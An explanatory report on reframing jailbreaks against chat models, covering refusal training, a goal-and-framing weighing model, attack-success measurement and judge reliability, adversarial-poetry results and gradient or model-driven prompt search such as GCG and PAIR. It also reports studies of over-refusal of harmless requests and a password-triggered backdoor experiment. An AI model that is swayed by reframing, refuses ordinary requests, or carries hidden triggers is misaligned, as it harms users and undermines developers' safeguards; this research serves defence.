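# Jailbreaks that reframe harmful requests, and why safety training misses them

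## How language models learn to refuse, and what a jailbreak is

Chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that write text in reply to text. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons, fraud or the abuse of private data. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with such a request anyway.

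Some jailbreaks look like noise, but others, called reframing attacks, read as ordinary prose. A reframing attack keeps the goal of a harmful request (what the user is trying to obtain) but changes the framing (the scenario, role, stated reason, tone and wording around that goal). For example, the user might present the request as a scene in a novel, a research question or a step in an authorised security test. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) calls this a goal-preserving framing attack. Whether such an attack works depends largely on what the model learned when its developers trained it to refuse.

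### Predicting text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Its basic task is to predict the next one. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To write a reply, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers turn such predictors into assistants, writes the probability of a whole text as a product of these predictions. For a text of only three tokens the product is

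$$P_\theta(x_1,x_2,x_3)=P_\theta(x_1)\cdot P_\theta(x_2\mid x_1)\cdot P_\theta(x_3\mid x_1,x_2)$$

Here $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the tokens, the upright bar means "given", and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly its internal units affect one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these units as arranged in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a more abstract representation. As the model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called its activations. Farzam and colleagues treat a layer's activations as a fixed function of the prompt, so the same text always yields the same numbers. Anyone with access to the model's internals can record these activations, and some defences against jailbreaks rely on doing so.

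Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For next-token prediction the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is near zero when the model gave that token a high probability and large when it gave it a low one. The gradient shows how to reduce it: for each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight grows slightly. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, pictures the loss as hilly ground in complete darkness. Someone who wants the lowest point can set down a ball, let it roll a little, stop it, and let it roll again. In symbols, each step changes every weight by

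$$\theta_i \to \theta_i-\epsilon\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_i}$$

where $J$ is the loss and $\epsilon$ a small step size. If the step is small enough the loss goes down, although the ball may come to rest in a dip that is not the lowest one.

The same calculation also works on the input. With the weights fixed, the gradient of the loss on a chosen answer with respect to the prompt indicates which changes to the prompt would make that answer more likely. Tokens are discrete, so the gradient is only a guide to which replacement to try next, but attackers can use it to search for effective prompts.

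### Training a model to refuse

A language model is first trained on enormous amounts of text. After this pre-training, it does little except continue the text it is given. Lambert describes a pre-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that is given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplies the name, then continues with other politicians, an executive order and fragments of calendar data. A model with further training names the president, gives the dates in office and stops.

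OpenAI established the standard recipe for that further training in 2022 with a model called InstructGPT. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example requests paired with good answers, which means they continue next-token training on this small, carefully chosen set. People then compare alternative answers to the same request, and a separate reward model learns from their preferences to score any answer. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes several answers to a request, the reward model scores them, and an update to the language model's weights makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

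Refusal training uses the same machinery. Developers add harmful requests to the fine-tuning data and pair each with a refusal, and during reinforcement learning they reward the model for refusing where it should. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the training objective as

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\sum_{i}\ell(x_h^i,y_r^i;\theta)+(1-\alpha)\sum_{j}\ell(x_b^j,y_a^j;\theta)$$

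where $x_h$ is a harmful request, $y_r$ a refusal, $x_b$ a harmless request, $y_a$ a helpful answer and $\ell$ the loss on one such pair. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. A larger $\alpha$ makes the model harder to jailbreak and may make it less reliable on everything else.

Each example in this objective is in effect a request labeled "refuse" or "answer." It doesn't show which words led to the label or what harm an answer would do. The model has to infer that by comparing the two sets of examples, and any feature that separates them will help lower the loss, even if it is unrelated to harm.

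Xue and colleagues measured the size of this effect. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from harmful training requests while keeping everything else. A request for help with deceptive advertising, for instance, also contains the harmless task of making a video and the phrase "can you help me". Before safety fine-tuning, their test model, a version of Llama 3 without its usual refusals, declined 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests. After fine-tuning on harmful examples alone, it declined all of them. With harmless examples mixed in and $\alpha$ at 0.2, it still declined 71%. This fell to 45% when the requests were reworded to resemble the originals only loosely, so closeness to the training examples mattered a good deal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports a compatible pattern in a small Qwen model. Fine-tuning it to refuse harmful requests also made it more likely to refuse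 requests that merely looked harmful, because the two are so similar from the standpoint of training.

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request. Lambert's usual example is a user who asks how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a program. Early chat models sometimes answered with a lecture about harming living beings. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) links such errors to surface cues in the wording, and finds that the formulaic refusal sentence in the training answers also contributes significantly. Lambert also attributes over-refusal to the standing instructions that developers give a deployed model and to the guidelines behind the training data, but notes that such errors have become less prominent.

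Jailbreaks rely on the opposite error, in which a model answers a request it should refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how refusal training at OpenAI taught models either to comply fully or to decline outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. The company's o3 model was also trained to reason about a written safety policy before answering. Even so, when Yuan and colleagues gave it two requests for exactly the same hazardous technical information, it answered the neutrally worded one in full and refused the one whose wording hinted at ill intent. The requests differed by a few words, and neither was elaborately disguised. OpenAI has since moved towards training that scores the safety of the answer.

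### What counts as a jailbreak

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, give a compact definition. Start with a harmful request $P_{\text{harm}}$ that a safety-trained model $M$ would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation $\mathcal{T}$ to get a new prompt $P_{\text{j}}=\mathcal{T}(P_{\text{harm}})$. The jailbreak succeeds if

$$\mathrm{Judge}\big(M(P_{\text{j}}),\,P_{\text{harm}}\big)=\text{true}$$

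that is, if a judge rules that the response to the transformed prompt fulfils the original request. The judge compares the answer with the original because the transformation may have changed the text too much for anyone to read the intent off it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, widen the definition slightly: an attacker may also tamper with the settings around the model, such as its standing instructions or the randomness with which it picks tokens.

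An attacker's options depend on their access to the model and their knowledge of its defences. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, and so can compute gradients and read activations. An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and read replies, but can practise on a different model first. Some developers publish their weights, as Meta does with Llama, which gives white-box access to anyone with suitable hardware. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the model's defence. Adaptive attacks are a much harder test of a defence than attacks that existed before it.

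### Scoring an attack

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain a harmful answer according to a stated judge. In practice an "attempt" often covers several tries at one goal. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the common form:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}_{J,K}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\exists\,t\le K_i:\;J(q_i,y_{it})=1\big]$$

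An attacker has $n$ harmful goals. For each goal $q_i$, the attacker collects $K_i$ responses $y_{it}$, up to a limit of $K$, and the goal counts as a success if the judge $J$ accepts at least one of them. More tries therefore raise the success rate even if the attack itself is no better. If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 90 tries will succeed about 60% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken careless comparisons between such rates to a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

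Judges come in roughly three kinds. Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains no stock refusal phrase. A classifier is a model trained specifically to label or score responses. The third kind is a general chat model with written grading instructions. Under StrongREJECT, a widely used set of such instructions, a refusal scores zero and any other response is scored on how specific and convincing it is.

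Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks against three open models on 50 harmful requests and scored the responses in all three ways. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. Keyword matching counted 144 of its 150 attempts (96.0%) as successes, while the chat-model judge counted 4 (2.7%). On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 responses selected for review only translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor help in doing harm.

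Neither judge was always the stricter one. In the same experiments, an attack that sets requests inside science fiction scored 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with the chat model. An attack that uses persuasion techniques scored 6.7% and 52.7%. Both are reframing attacks, the kind this report covers, so the choice of judge can determine whether such an attack looks negligible or serious. The study had no human labels for these responses, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate.

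Nguyen and colleagues sent each request to an older Llama model 100 times without disguising it. Keyword matching counted the model's refusal as broken for every request, and the chat-model judge counted it as broken for half. Some of the outputs were incoherent or off topic, but the result still suggests that one refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, had human labels for 596 responses from another collection. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the responses that people had marked harmful, and about one in six of its alarms was false. Three chat-model judges raised false alarms at roughly similar or lower rates but caught only 6%, 17% and 65% of the harmful responses. The judges were small open models using instructions that Gao had not tuned, so the figures may not hold for the strongest current models.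 *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) raises the broader concern that chat-model judges become unreliable when the attack, the target model or the data change. A new jailbreak usually changes at least one of these.

### Reframing among other jailbreaks

Xu and colleagues sort attacks into seven types by their main mechanism. Grouping them more coarsely, by what happens to the text, is enough to distinguish reframing attacks from similar ones.

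Some attacks append a string of tokens that means nothing to people but makes the model more likely to comply. Attackers usually find these strings by automated search. Other attacks encode the request, for example in a cipher, so that it no longer resembles the plain requests in the safety training. Attackers can also hide instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads during another task, and the person who gave it that task may be the victim. Multi-turn attacks spread the request over a series of messages that look innocuous individually but together build the context for a harmful answer.

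A reframing attack can fit in a single, coherent message in plain language. It can overlap with other kinds of jailbreak, since an automated search can produce fluent reframings as well as gibberish, and a fictional scenario can run through a long conversation. A filter can look for the odd structure of a nonsense string, but reframed requests have no such fixed structure. Farzam and colleagues argue that this is why defences that depend on structural oddities, or on the signature of a particular harmful goal, can fail against them.

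## Goal and framing: what changes and what stays the same

Psychologists studied framing in people long before anyone applied the idea to language models. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, told students that a disease was about to kill 600 people and asked them to choose between two programs against it. In one version, the first program would save 200 people for certain, and the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the 152 students who read this version, 72% chose the certain program. Another 155 students read that 400 people would die under the first program, and that under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the certain program. Saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die, so both groups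 faced the same choice.

The best-known medical example contrasts "90% survival" with "10% mortality". In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians imagined they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. All three groups found surgery more attractive when the figures gave the chance of living rather than dying. *Puzzle Surgery or Radiation*, a short teaching text, reports that 84% of physicians chose surgery after reading that one-month survival was 90%, and 50% chose it after reading that mortality in the first month was 10%.

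Favorable wording can push people in different directions, so knowing that wording matters is not enough to predict its effect. In the disease problem, it drew people to the safe option. In the cancer problem, it drew them to surgery, which carries the more immediate risk of death, and *Numbers do not add up* (2021) treats this as a reversal of the classical effect.

In all these cases the two descriptions are logically equivalent, which anyone can check by subtraction. Framing theory also covers a looser kind of case. Farzam and colleagues draw on a 2007 review by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, which separates a message's content from its presentation. Some framings keep the central proposition but stress different considerations, so the audience gives those more weight. Most reframing attacks resemble this looser kind. They add characters, purposes and settings,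 so we can't confirm by arithmetic that the request is still the same.

### A weighing model of compliance

Farzam and colleagues apply the division to prompts. They write a prompt as

$$X=\mathcal{S}(G,F)$$

where $G$ is the goal, $F$ is the framing, and $\mathcal{S}$ stands for whatever process turns the two into a text $X$. Each goal corresponds to one task $T$, the work that would satisfy it. If the goal is an explanation of some process, the task is to write that explanation. The language model then complies if

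$$\Pi(X)=\omega(F)^{\top}(r_T-b_T)>U$$

and refuses otherwise. Both $r_T$ and $b_T$ are lists of numbers with one entry for each consideration that bears on the decision, such as usefulness or harm. The entries of $r_T$ are the rewards of doing the task, and those of $b_T$ are the penalties for content that violates the safety policy. The framing supplies a third list, $\omega(F)$, which gives the weight of each consideration. The symbol $\top$ means that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. That sum is the preference score $\Pi(X)$, and $U$ is a threshold that the model acquires in safety training.

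Suppose that there are two considerations, usefulness and harm, that $r_T-b_T=(0.6,\,-0.9)$, and that $U=0$. A plain request has what Farzam and colleagues call a null framing, in which every weight is 1. Its score is

$$1\times 0.6+1\times(-0.9)=-0.3$$

so the model refuses. Now put the same request into a framing that plays up its usefulness and plays down its harm, with weights $(1.4,\,0.6)$:

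$$1.4\times 0.6+0.6\times(-0.9)=0.84-0.54=+0.30$$

The model complies, although the task is exactly as useful and as harmful as before.

With these numbers, any framing succeeds if its weight on usefulness is more than 1.5 times its weight on harm. A milder framing with weights $(1.2,\,0.9)$ gives −0.09 and still fails. Raising the threshold to 0.3 would stop the successful framing, but the model would then over-refuse, rejecting plain, harmless requests with a usefulness of 0.3 or less. In this model, framing can only make a harmful task succeed if the task scores above zero on at least one consideration, because positive weights can't turn all-negative scores into a positive total.

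The formula is borrowed from expectancy-value theory in psychology, which treats a person's attitude as a weighted sum of considerations. Farzam and colleagues propose that framing sets such weights in a language model, but they do not estimate the weights, rewards or penalties for any real model. They find partly separate traces of goal and framing in models' activations, which their jailbreak detector uses, but those traces could exist even if the model never adds up a score. The formula is also deterministic, whereas a real model may refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next.

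Nobody has measured the weights, so one can always choose them after the fact to fit a single refusal or answer. Several results together could still contradict the formula. Suppose that one framing gets the model to do task A but not task B, another gets it to do B but not A, and both tasks are somewhat useful and somewhat harmful. With two considerations and a threshold of zero, no positive weights can produce this pattern, because the framing with the higher ratio of usefulness weight to harm weight must work for every task that the other works for. To fit the pattern, the formula would need more considerations, a different threshold or framing effects that depend on the goal.

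### Whether the two can be separated

To study goals and framings separately, Farzam and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing prompts, changing either the goal or the framing while keeping the other fixed. Including the plain requests, the collection has 6,269 prompts. The researchers concede that many combinations of goal and framing produce incoherent or implausible text. For example, an authorised security test is a plausible framing for a question about a company's network, but not for a request for a wedding speech. The framing therefore often reveals something about the goal, and a method meant to detect only the framing may be detecting the goal as well.

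Some of the examples in the collection also change the goal. One harmful goal is a set of instructions for bribery in university admissions, but the reframed version asks for a message in which a worried friend describes the family's situation and seeks advice. A model could write that message in full without explaining anything about bribery. Reframing can also make a request more harmful. One goal that the collection labels harmless is a description of how cults have indoctrinated people, but the version set in a novel asks for step-by-step techniques of manipulation. Farzam and colleagues report no check that the rewritten prompts kept their goals, so an unknown share of the differences they attribute to framing may be differences in what the prompts ask for.

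The novelist's scene is hard to classify because the user may want the scene itself or may be using it to get something else. The goal is the scene if a vivid one with vague or invented technical detail would satisfy the user, but if only a correct and complete procedure would do, the goal is the procedure and the novel is framing. One of the original prompts in the collection asks for a film scene in which a student learns to use software for cheating in an exam. A screenwriter could write it with a few lines of dialogue and a shot of a laptop, without teaching viewers how to cheat. However, the collection lists the plain goal of this prompt as a guide to cheating. A user who wants the scene and one who wants the guide could both write the same prompt.

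Another difficulty arises when two requests ask for the same facts but give different reasons. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 a pair of requests close to this case, and the model answered the neutrally worded one but refused the one that hinted at ill intent. Both requests have the same goal in the sense used here, because the same answer would satisfy both, and the stated reason is part of the framing. But a reason can add information, unlike a change from "200 saved" to "400 die". If the reason is true, the answer may do less harm.

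The weighing model cannot represent this, because its penalties depend only on the task. We also couldn't tell from the language model's behavior which part of the formula had changed. In the example above, harm contributes $0.6\times(-0.9)=-0.54$ to the score under the successful framing. A model that gave harm its full weight but estimated it at 0.54 would get the same figure. Giving a known harm too little weight is a mistake, but lowering the estimate is sensible if there is good evidence for the stated reason, which text alone can rarely verify. So a model that changes its answer when the reason changes is not necessarily inconsistent in the way Tversky and Kahneman's students were.

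An experiment in *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) helps separate changes in meaning from changes in presentation. It used 108 matched sets of prompts, each containing a statement, the same statement turned into a question, and that question followed by an affirmation of the original claim. Qwen3.5-VL-27B refused 29.6% of the statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the affirmed questions.

A question does not commit anyone to a claim, so some of the 21-point fall from statement to question may reflect a real difference in meaning. Affirming the claim restored only 11 of those points. In 13 sets, the model refused the statement but neither of the other versions. All 13 outputs for the affirmed questions kept and endorsed the original claim, while none of the 12 valid outputs for the bare questions did. In at least these 13 sets, the affirmed question's change in presentation was enough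 to avoid a refusal even though the output still made the claim.

### Checking whether the goal survived

Researchers can compare the reframed prompt with the original before any model answers it. *DARWIN* (2026), which covers automatically generated jailbreaks and filters against them, uses GPT-4o for this comparison. To pass, the reframed prompt must keep the requested action, the intended outcome and any targets or constraints essential to the original goal. It fails if it only shares the original's topic, keeps only part of the goal, leaves the goal ambiguous, or replaces the harmful help with prevention, criticism or general discussion.

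*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), on AI agents that operate computers, instead scores rewritten prompts from 0 to 100. A prompt scores 100 if it has the same goal in different words, 75 if a minor constraint or sub-task has changed, and 50 if the main goal remains but a significant secondary goal has been added or removed. This kind of scale records small changes, but someone still has to choose the score below which a rewritten prompt no longer counts as the same request.

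A rewritten prompt may keep the goal of the original request and still get a useless answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) guards against this in tests of monitors, which are classifiers that flag harmful prompts. The attacks in these tests rewrite harmful requests as narratives. If a rewrite made the request harmless, it would get past the monitor without showing any weakness in it. An attack therefore counts as a success only if the monitor misses it and an automated judge, given the original request, finds the answer at least as harmful as the baseline answer.

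An answer can also look harmful but be wrong. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, distinguish non-refusal from an operational answer, which is correct, complete and possible to carry out. Correctness matters because most of these requests are for a procedure, including 94.7% of a sample of 322 multi-step items from five datasets. Their method, SEAV, splits an answer into steps, checks each step against web searches, checks that the order works, and scores how well someone could follow the result. On three of four public benchmarks, SEAV reclassified 22.1% to 51.0% of a sample of earlier "successes" as invalid.

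To test how often judges accept plausible but wrong answers, Wu and colleagues collected 154 responses that models had written to look harmful but contain deliberate errors. StrongREJECT, the grading instructions described earlier, accepted 95.5% of them as jailbreaks, and SEAV still accepted 42.2%. Nobody verified that every response was wrong, so a few of these acceptances may be correct. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues rearranged the steps of ordinary how-to guides into an order that could not work. StrongREJECT changed its verdict on 1.5% of the guides it had first accepted, and SEAV on 61.0%.

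The right standard for judging a jailbreak depends on the claim. If a developer's policy requires a refusal, any other response is a failure, even if it is nonsense. Showing that the attacker got what the original request sought takes more evidence. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) examined 12,000 responses from ten open models to harmful requests, some of them rewritten in another script or spelling. The models often did not refuse the rewritten requests, but at most 4.5% of responses in any rewritten condition contained specific harmful content. The largest model had 27 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and more capable models might give more useful answers.

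### Requests rewritten as verse

The largest of these tests of style alone used poetry. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) took 1,200 harmful prompts from a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons and had the model DeepSeek-R1 turn each into verse. They sent each original and its poem once to 25 models from nine providers. Three of those models, including DeepSeek-R1, judged the responses by majority vote. The average share of unsafe responses rose from 8.1% for prose to 43.1% for verse.

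| Provider | Unsafe responses, prose | Unsafe responses, verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

The word "universal" in the title is too strong. The rates for OpenAI and Anthropic stayed below 10%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe responses to verse (0.6%) than to prose (2.3%). All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is a poor guide to how these companies' current models would perform.

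The check that each poem kept the original goal was weak. Bisconti and colleagues instructed DeepSeek-R1 to preserve the original task, then confirmed that each poem still fell into the same hazard category, discarding fewer than 1%. Two requests can both concern privacy and still seek quite different things, so this check would not satisfy the stricter rule in *DARWIN*. They accept that turning a request into verse causes "minor semantic drift". If a poem asks for something vaguer or milder than the original, a model may answer it more readily for that reason alone.

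The scoring also doesn't require a response to achieve the original goal. A response counts as unsafe if it contains usable instructions or merely engages with a harmful request in a compliant way. The 43.1% therefore measures how often the models complied with a poem, and the share of answers that would have helped anyone carry out the original request could be considerably lower. Bisconti and colleagues think their rates are more likely too low, because they labeled conservatively, and human annotators agreed strongly with the judges on a sample of 600 outputs. But the annotators used the same rubric, so their agreement is little evidence that the answers were useful. The comparison with prose is more reliable, since the same rubric applied to both versions. A lenient rubric alone would not explain why DeepSeek's rate rose from 10% to 72%, although a change in the goal between the prose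 and the poems might account for part of the rise.

Whether a poem conveys its goal also depends on the model reading it. In OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the share of responses to verse prompts that were unsafe was 1.5% for the smallest model, 3.7% for the middle one and 6.1% for the largest. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models may fail to work out the request behind the metaphors, in which case their lower rates are partly due to incomprehension. But OpenAI's two open-weight models show the reverse pattern, with 23.3% for the smaller and 8.9% for the larger.

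In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) looked for the poetic feature that leads a model to give unsafe responses. Qwen3-14B responded unsafely to 10.4% of the prose prompts and 46.9% of the poems. For 30 pairs of prose prompts and poems, they removed one poetic feature at a time from the poems and added it to the prose. No single feature reliably determined whether the response was unsafe. Removing rhyme moved 5 of the 30 poems towards refusal, and adding it turned 7 of the 30 prose refusals into unsafe answers.

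In those seven cases, the rhyme itself was not the cause. To make the lines rhyme, the researchers had replaced overtly harmful words, which tend to trigger refusals. When they tested vocabulary directly, moving the harmful terms from the prose into the poems changed the outcomes, but substituting fairly neutral terms did not. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that many small irregularities of style add up, partly by keeping out words that the model learned to refuse in training. The test used only 30 pairs and one mid-sized model, so it cannot show how much of the effect in the other models comes from vocabulary.

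## Finding a framing by optimisation

Bisconti and colleagues chose verse in advance and sent each poem to each model once. Software can also search for wording by trying many prompts, measuring how close each one brings the model to a chosen reply, and keeping the best. Researchers often study such searches with harmless target replies, because the mathematics is the same for any reply.

### Scoring a prompt

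Suppose the aim is to make a model answer "blue". Each prompt $p$ gives "blue" some probability of being the next token. The search looks for the prompt that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(p)=-\log P(\text{blue}\mid p)+\lambda\,R(p)$$

The target term, $-\log P(\text{blue}\mid p)$, is the same loss developers use in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the prompt changes. If the target has several tokens, their probabilities multiply, so their losses add.

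$R(p)$ is a penalty for unnatural text, and $\lambda$, which is zero or positive, sets how much it counts. A common choice for $R$ is the average loss on the prompt's own tokens:

$$R(p)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(p_i\mid p_1,\dots,p_{i-1})$$

This measure is low when each token is easy to predict from the ones before it. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) found that it agreed closely with human ratings of fluency (a correlation of 0.94), although a very low value can mean that the text repeats itself.

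### Why a word cannot be nudged

An image is easier to optimise than a sentence. A program can make one pixel slightly brighter, and the gradient predicts well how such a small step will change the loss. A token can only be replaced with a different token, and the gradient predicts the effect of that larger change less reliably. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (2025) describes one solution, in which the program freely adjusts the numbers that represent a token and then replaces them with the nearest real token. Another is to keep real tokens throughout and use the gradient only to guess which replacement would help.

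An example with invented numbers shows how the guess works. The prompt is "The color of the ___ is", with one position to fill from a vocabulary of three words: "grass", "sky" and "azul" (Spanish for "blue"). The search starts with "grass", which gives "blue" a probability of 0.02 and therefore a loss of 3.91.

Write the choice of word as three numbers, with 1 for the word in use and 0 for the others, so that "grass" is $(1,0,0)$ and "sky" is $(0,1,0)$. The model's arithmetic also works for values in between, such as $(0.9,\,0.1,\,0)$, even though no text corresponds to them. This is what makes a gradient possible. Suppose the slopes of the loss for the three numbers are $(0.5,\,-1.5,\,-0.7)$. Replacing "grass" with "sky" lowers the first number by 1 and raises the second by 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

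$$-0.5+(-1.5)=-2.0$$

For "azul" the estimate is $-0.5+(-0.7)=-1.2$. The search then runs the model on both candidates to get the true losses.

| Word | Estimated loss | Probability of "blue" | True loss | $R$ | Total with $\lambda=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grass | (start) | 0.02 | 3.91 | 3.0 | 4.51 |
| sky | 1.91 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 2.9 | 1.18 |
| azul | 2.71 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 4.5 | 1.26 |

The gradient was right that both words would help but put them in the wrong order. Without a fluency penalty, "azul" wins.

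With three words the gradient saves no work, because one could run the model on all of them. But with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of an early Llama vocabulary, a ten-token prompt has 320,000 possible single-token replacements, and there are about $10^{45}$ possible prompts of that length. One gradient calculation estimates the effect of each of these replacements, and the search directly checks only a shortlist. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes this combination as having the speed of the estimate and the accuracy of the direct check.

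In 2018, a method called HotFlip used gradients to find word changes that made a text classifier give the wrong label, and in 2020 AutoPrompt used gradients to write prompts for ordinary language tasks. Andy Zou and colleagues applied this kind of search to safety-trained chat models in 2023 and called their method greedy coordinate gradient. "Coordinate" refers to changing one position at a time, and "greedy" to keeping the checked candidate with the lowest loss.

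### How good the estimate is

*GlitchMiner* (2024) points out that this kind of estimate is most accurate close to the current token, and replacing a whole word is rarely a small step. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) measured how much this matters in a search for prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Among the replacements shortlisted using the gradient, highly ranked ones were barely more likely to help than the rest, though they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. Many other replacements helped despite their low gradient ranking.

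The search can also get stuck. When Cardoso and colleagues ran it several times from the same starting prompt, the results typically differed by a fifth of the strongest activation known from ordinary text. Graham and colleagues trained small models to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained a password, then used a gradient search to look for the password. The search found one-token passwords in 5.1% of cases and never found passwords of two or three tokens. Getting one token of a longer password right does not change the model's answers, so the search gets no signal that it is closer.

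### Gibberish and the price of fluency

With $\lambda=0$, the objective rewards only the reply. Most sequences of tokens are not sentences, so a search that doesn't favour sentences will usually end on a sequence that isn't one. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) took 100 ordinary instructions, collected 100 answers to each from the open model Vicuna, and searched for a different prompt for each instruction that would make the same answers likely. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search returned "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno".

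The garbled prompt is less random than it looks. It contains "aerate soil" and "ways", and "két" is Hungarian for "two". GPT-4's guess at the original prompt, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", left out the "two". The garbled prompt also produced answers much closer to the original's than GPT-4's guess did. On the scale that Melamed and colleagues used, where zero means identical answer probabilities, the garbled prompt scored 3.7 and GPT-4's guess scored 19.4.

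In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) analysed ten-token prompts of this kind, which they had optimised using only the target term to make models complete a particular sentence. In 73% of the prompts for their main model, they could delete at least one token without changing the output. They suggest that these tokens are there because the search fixes the length in advance and has to fill every position. Of the remaining tokens, some were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace, and others were keywords loosely related to the output. The last token was usually readable and almost impossible to replace, since the output has to continue from it.

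A fluency penalty makes the text more natural but usually weakens its effect. In the three-word example, "sky" replaces "azul" as the best choice once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.15, which lowers the probability of "blue" from 0.70 to 0.55. Adding a penalty could never improve the target term for a perfect search, because the search could already choose the fluent prompt without one. Real searches get stuck, however, so a penalty might help by steering them away from gibberish prompts that they can't improve further.

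The evidence for this is weak. Melamed and colleagues found that prompts optimised without a fluency penalty came closer to the original than penalised ones in 70% of comparisons. The penalised prompts did contain fewer strange tokens, and they still beat GPT-4's guesses 81% of the time. Cardoso and colleagues tested the idea of dead ends directly and found that heavier penalties hindered the search across their whole set of features. A moderate penalty didn't make the prompts easier for human raters to interpret. However, *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) cites earlier work in which fluency improved both readability and performance, though it gives the penalty a weight of only 0.003. A light penalty may therefore do little harm to the search, but it also does little to steer it towards proper sentences.

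### Letting a model do the rewriting

Many documented reframing attacks don't use gradients. In Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), a language model rewrites a request, gets feedback on the result and rewrites it again. Farzam and colleagues name PAIR as the well-known example of a goal-preserving framing attack and contrast it with attacks like Zou's, which leave conspicuous oddities in the tokens. Language models write fluent prose by default, so the search needs no fluency penalty.

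The term "textual gradients" can obscure the difference. It comes from *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for improving prompts for tasks such as detecting hate speech and jailbreak attempts. A language model looks at the errors that a prompt led to, describes the prompt's flaws in words, and edits the prompt to fix them. The paper calls the description a gradient because it is supposed to show how to change the prompt. It involves no derivative, and anyone who can send the model prompts can obtain such a description.

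Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested whether such feedback behaves like a gradient. If it did, training on wrong answers should make the prompt worse. They replaced the correct answers in three sets of questions with incorrect ones, and the resulting prompts did not do significantly worse. They attribute this to the feedback mostly yielding general advice, such as to reason step by step or keep the answer short, which doesn't depend on the right answer to any one question. The experiment could reliably detect only large effects, so wrong answers may still do some harm, but the clear drop in performance expected from a true gradient did not appear.

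The better kind of search depends on the task. Graham and colleagues compared a fluency-penalised gradient search with rewriting by GPT-4o on two harmless tasks. The first was to activate an internal feature. Counting only reasonably fluent text, the gradient search did better on 97% of the features, even though GPT-4o had a description of each feature and examples that activated it. The second was to edit one sentence of a short story so that a particular word would come next. GPT-4o did best here, because it had been told the word and could work out what sort of sentence would lead up to it. The gradient is more useful when the target is hard to put into words.

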